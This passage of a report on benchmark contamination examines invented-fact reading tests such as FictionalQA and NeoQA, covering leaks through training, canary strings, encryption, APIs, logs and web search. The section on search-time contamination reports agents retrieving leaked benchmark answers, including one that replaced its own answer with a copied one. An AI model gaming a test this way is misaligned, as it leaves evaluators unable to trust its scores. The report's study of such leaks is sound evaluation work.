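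It is less clear that the models learned the facts. In one experiment, the team trained models on documents covering two thirds of the events, then asked them questions about all the events. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About events in the training documents (1,984) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| About the other events (1,052) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

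The difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement must have come from something other than the facts in question, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned general patterns in the fictional text.

The poor answer options explain some of the improvement. "Western and Eastern" is an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training. Of the questions the model got right only after training, it had originally chosen "Western and Eastern" on 26% of those about events it had trained on and 30% of those about other events. A model can learn to reject that option without learning anything about a particular event.

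Some evidence suggests that the models also learned facts. In another experiment, they trained on ten documents for every event instead of fifteen documents for two thirds of the events. Accuracy rose further, although the amount of text was about the same. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also cite earlier work that trained very small models only on invented biographies and recorded when they could first answer questions about the people. So models can probably learn invented facts much as they learn real ones, but FictionalQA does not measure this cleanly.

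### When only the documents leak

A benchmark maker who publishes the documents but withholds the questions is therefore not safe from contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this derivative contamination, where the source material leaked but the test items did not. Their example is a private medical test built from published case reports.

If the gain comes from general patterns, it also extends to new questions from the same source. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on duplicates of some benchmark items improves scores on other items from the same benchmark. RepLiQA's leakage gap could miss this kind of leak, because scores might rise about equally on the leaked and unleaked parts.

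A leaked benchmark would make up a far smaller share of real training data than it did in the experiment. NeoQA's 1,800 articles contain about 640,000 tokens, less than a millionth of a training set of one trillion tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether such a small share has any effect.

Copies on other websites would increase the benchmark's share of the training text, and the filters that developers use to select good text can also increase it. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English model, found that some of these filters rank benchmark questions very highly. If a filter keeps only the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the remaining text.

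### Encrypted files

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) recommend encrypting test files and publishing the key next to them, for example as a zip archive with a stated password. Anyone who wants to read the files still can, but the programs that collect web pages for training can't, because they don't look for the password. Compressing the files without encrypting them is not enough, because some of those programs unpack archives automatically.

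They also recommend a no-derivatives licence, which forbids people from sharing altered versions, including unencrypted ones. But it also forbids anyone else from publishing a corrected or translated version.

Glockner and colleagues followed both recommendations for NeoQA. But they printed parts of the restaurant story in plain text in their paper, including the question about Selvia Renek and the two sentences that answer it. Jacovi and colleagues warn against a similar practice, publishing papers that include the worked examples used in prompts. A few exposed questions hardly affect the total score, but researchers could leave them out of the test.

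Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on developers wanting clean tests. They report no experiment comparing how often encrypted and unencrypted benchmarks end up in training data.

### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary string, is a long random code that a benchmark maker puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, popularized the idea.

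Canary strings have a poor record of keeping documents out of training data. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, as several older models could. The post also says that Google chooses not to filter by marker strings and removes benchmark data in other ways. A model that can reproduce the string has not necessarily trained on the test questions, since blog posts about AI testing also contain it, but its developer did not remove every document with the string.

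Many benchmarks have no marker. *Excess Separability* (2026) names four widely used ones, including MMLU and ARC. Other people can also remove a marker when they copy a benchmark. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found such copies of two difficult benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. A filter that looks only for the marker would miss them.

### Private test sets

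Keeping the test private is safer, but some benchmarks publish the questions and hide only the answers. This does little to protect a reading test, because anyone with the documents can work out the answers. Jacovi and colleagues add that websites that score submissions against hidden answers are costly to run and tend to close.

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, the leak of the items themselves. The other four come from source documents, events whose outcomes become known, familiar patterns, and answers that a model finds during the test. An invented benchmark can avoid the first two of these. Its maker can keep the source documents private, because documents like those about Corvin Drast exist only for the test, while medical case reports are public before anyone writes a test about them. Invented events also have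 no real outcome for a later model to learn. Familiar patterns remain a problem if the maker publishes similar examples.

A generator makes it easier to replace a private set after a leak. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, creates its 1,200 private items from a secret key. If they leak, a new key can produce a new set. Its makers also published a hash of the items, a short code computed from them that would change if anyone altered them. Outsiders can't read the items but could later check that they haven't changed. The same approach would suit PhantomWiki's worlds.

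Private tests require trust in whoever runs them, and developers can still tune a model to the test by submitting it many times. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* describes a way to publish the test instead. The maker writes questions with several correct answers and picks one of them at random as the gold answer. For example, a question could ask for either the year in which Drast occupied Brelmark or the year after. Both 1865 and 1866 would be correct, but only the one picked as the gold answer would be scored as correct.

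A model that reads perfectly would score about 50% on such questions. A score above 60% on 400 of them would be very unlikely by luck, so it would suggest that the model had seen the gold answers. This check would not detect a leak of the documents, because the documents don't show which of the two years the maker picked.

### Leaks through APIs and test logs

To test a commercial model, researchers usually send the questions to its developer's servers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Jacovi and colleagues treat any test data sent this way as compromised unless the developer promises not to train on it, and they advise against testing models without such a promise. OpenAI has made this promise for certain API calls since March 2023, but the promise did not cover questions typed into ChatGPT.

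For many invented benchmarks, this exposure begins before the test is finished. GPT-4o wrote the stories in NeoQA and FictionalQA, so the company running the model received each story as soon as it was written. Under the strict rule of Jacovi and colleagues, both benchmarks would count as compromised for that company's later models unless it had promised not to train on data from those calls, though this does not mean that anyone trained on the stories.

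*TRUCE* describes a system that tests a model on private data without revealing the data to the model's owner. It can use secure hardware, which adds almost no overhead, or cryptography, which is slower but still practical.

Published test logs can also leak a benchmark's contents. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a benchmark whose questions were not allowed to be published, so its records stored only a code for each prompt. A search of the records before release still found 5,669 matches for fragments of the questions in 198 files, because the models had repeated the questions in their written reasoning. In a reading test, the reasoning is likely to quote the documents as well.

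### Answers found by web search during the test

A model that has never trained on a benchmark can still look up the answers if it has web access during the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wasn't supposed to have and wouldn't have in real use.

Han and colleagues documented this in 2025 with three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Users had to request access to the official version, but other people had uploaded open copies. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one from the copy.

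Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. There were so few of these questions that the total score changed by half a point at most. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents almost never retrieved anything from the site, possibly because their search tools couldn't read its dataset pages. Han and colleagues looked only for copies on Hugging Face, so they probably missed leaks elsewhere.

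Older tests are more exposed. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical benchmarks, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi agent. The agent found answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and got about 95% of those right. Web search raised its total score from 72% to 87%. If the affected questions were of average difficulty, the leaked answers account for about 5 of those 15 points.

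A high leak rate can have little effect on scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Developers now check for this. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Anthropic then blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

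None of these cases involves an invented benchmark, but invented names would make a leak easy to find. A search for "Selvia Renek" would probably lead straight to NeoQA's paper or an unencrypted copy of its data, while a search for a real doctor or disease returns thousands of pages besides the test.

The same invented names make leaks easier to detect. When an agent finds the answer to a question about a real disease, a researcher has to judge whether it did legitimate research or found the benchmark itself. But no genuine news site reports on the fictional Selvia Renek, so any web page about her in an agent's log almost certainly comes from the benchmark.

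The surest protection is to give agents a fixed collection of documents and no access to the open web, as Wang and colleagues recommend. The search tests in SynthWorlds and PhantomEnvironments already work this way. They therefore can't measure how well an agent handles the real web, which many users want to know.

### When a model learns fiction as fact

Realistic fiction may also affect people who never use the benchmark. FictionalQA prompts GPT-4o to closely imitate real news articles and encyclopedia entries, with references and links, and to avoid the word "fictional" in the premises. A program that collects web text is unlikely to recognise such a document as invented, and a model trained on it could repeat its contents as fact.

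This is an inference, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not test whether their models repeated the stories in ordinary conversation. They did test whether the training damaged the models' knowledge of real facts. The models became slightly worse at predicting the answers to TriviaQA questions, but the same happened after training on ordinary web text alone, so the fiction probably did not cause the decline.

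Texts about wholly invented subjects will probably do little harm, because few people will ask a chatbot about Lila Sorvino's ice cream carts. The risk is greater when a text attaches invented events to real names, as in RepLiQA's article about Greenfield University or the football transfers that Amalvy and Huang predicted. A chatbot could pick up such claims in training or find them in a web search.

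A visible label in every published document, such as "This text was invented for a test", would reduce the risk. Test software could remove the label before a model reads the document, so the test would be just as realistic. Like a marker string, the label works only if people who copy the documents leave it in, but readers and search agents can interpret it without looking up a code.
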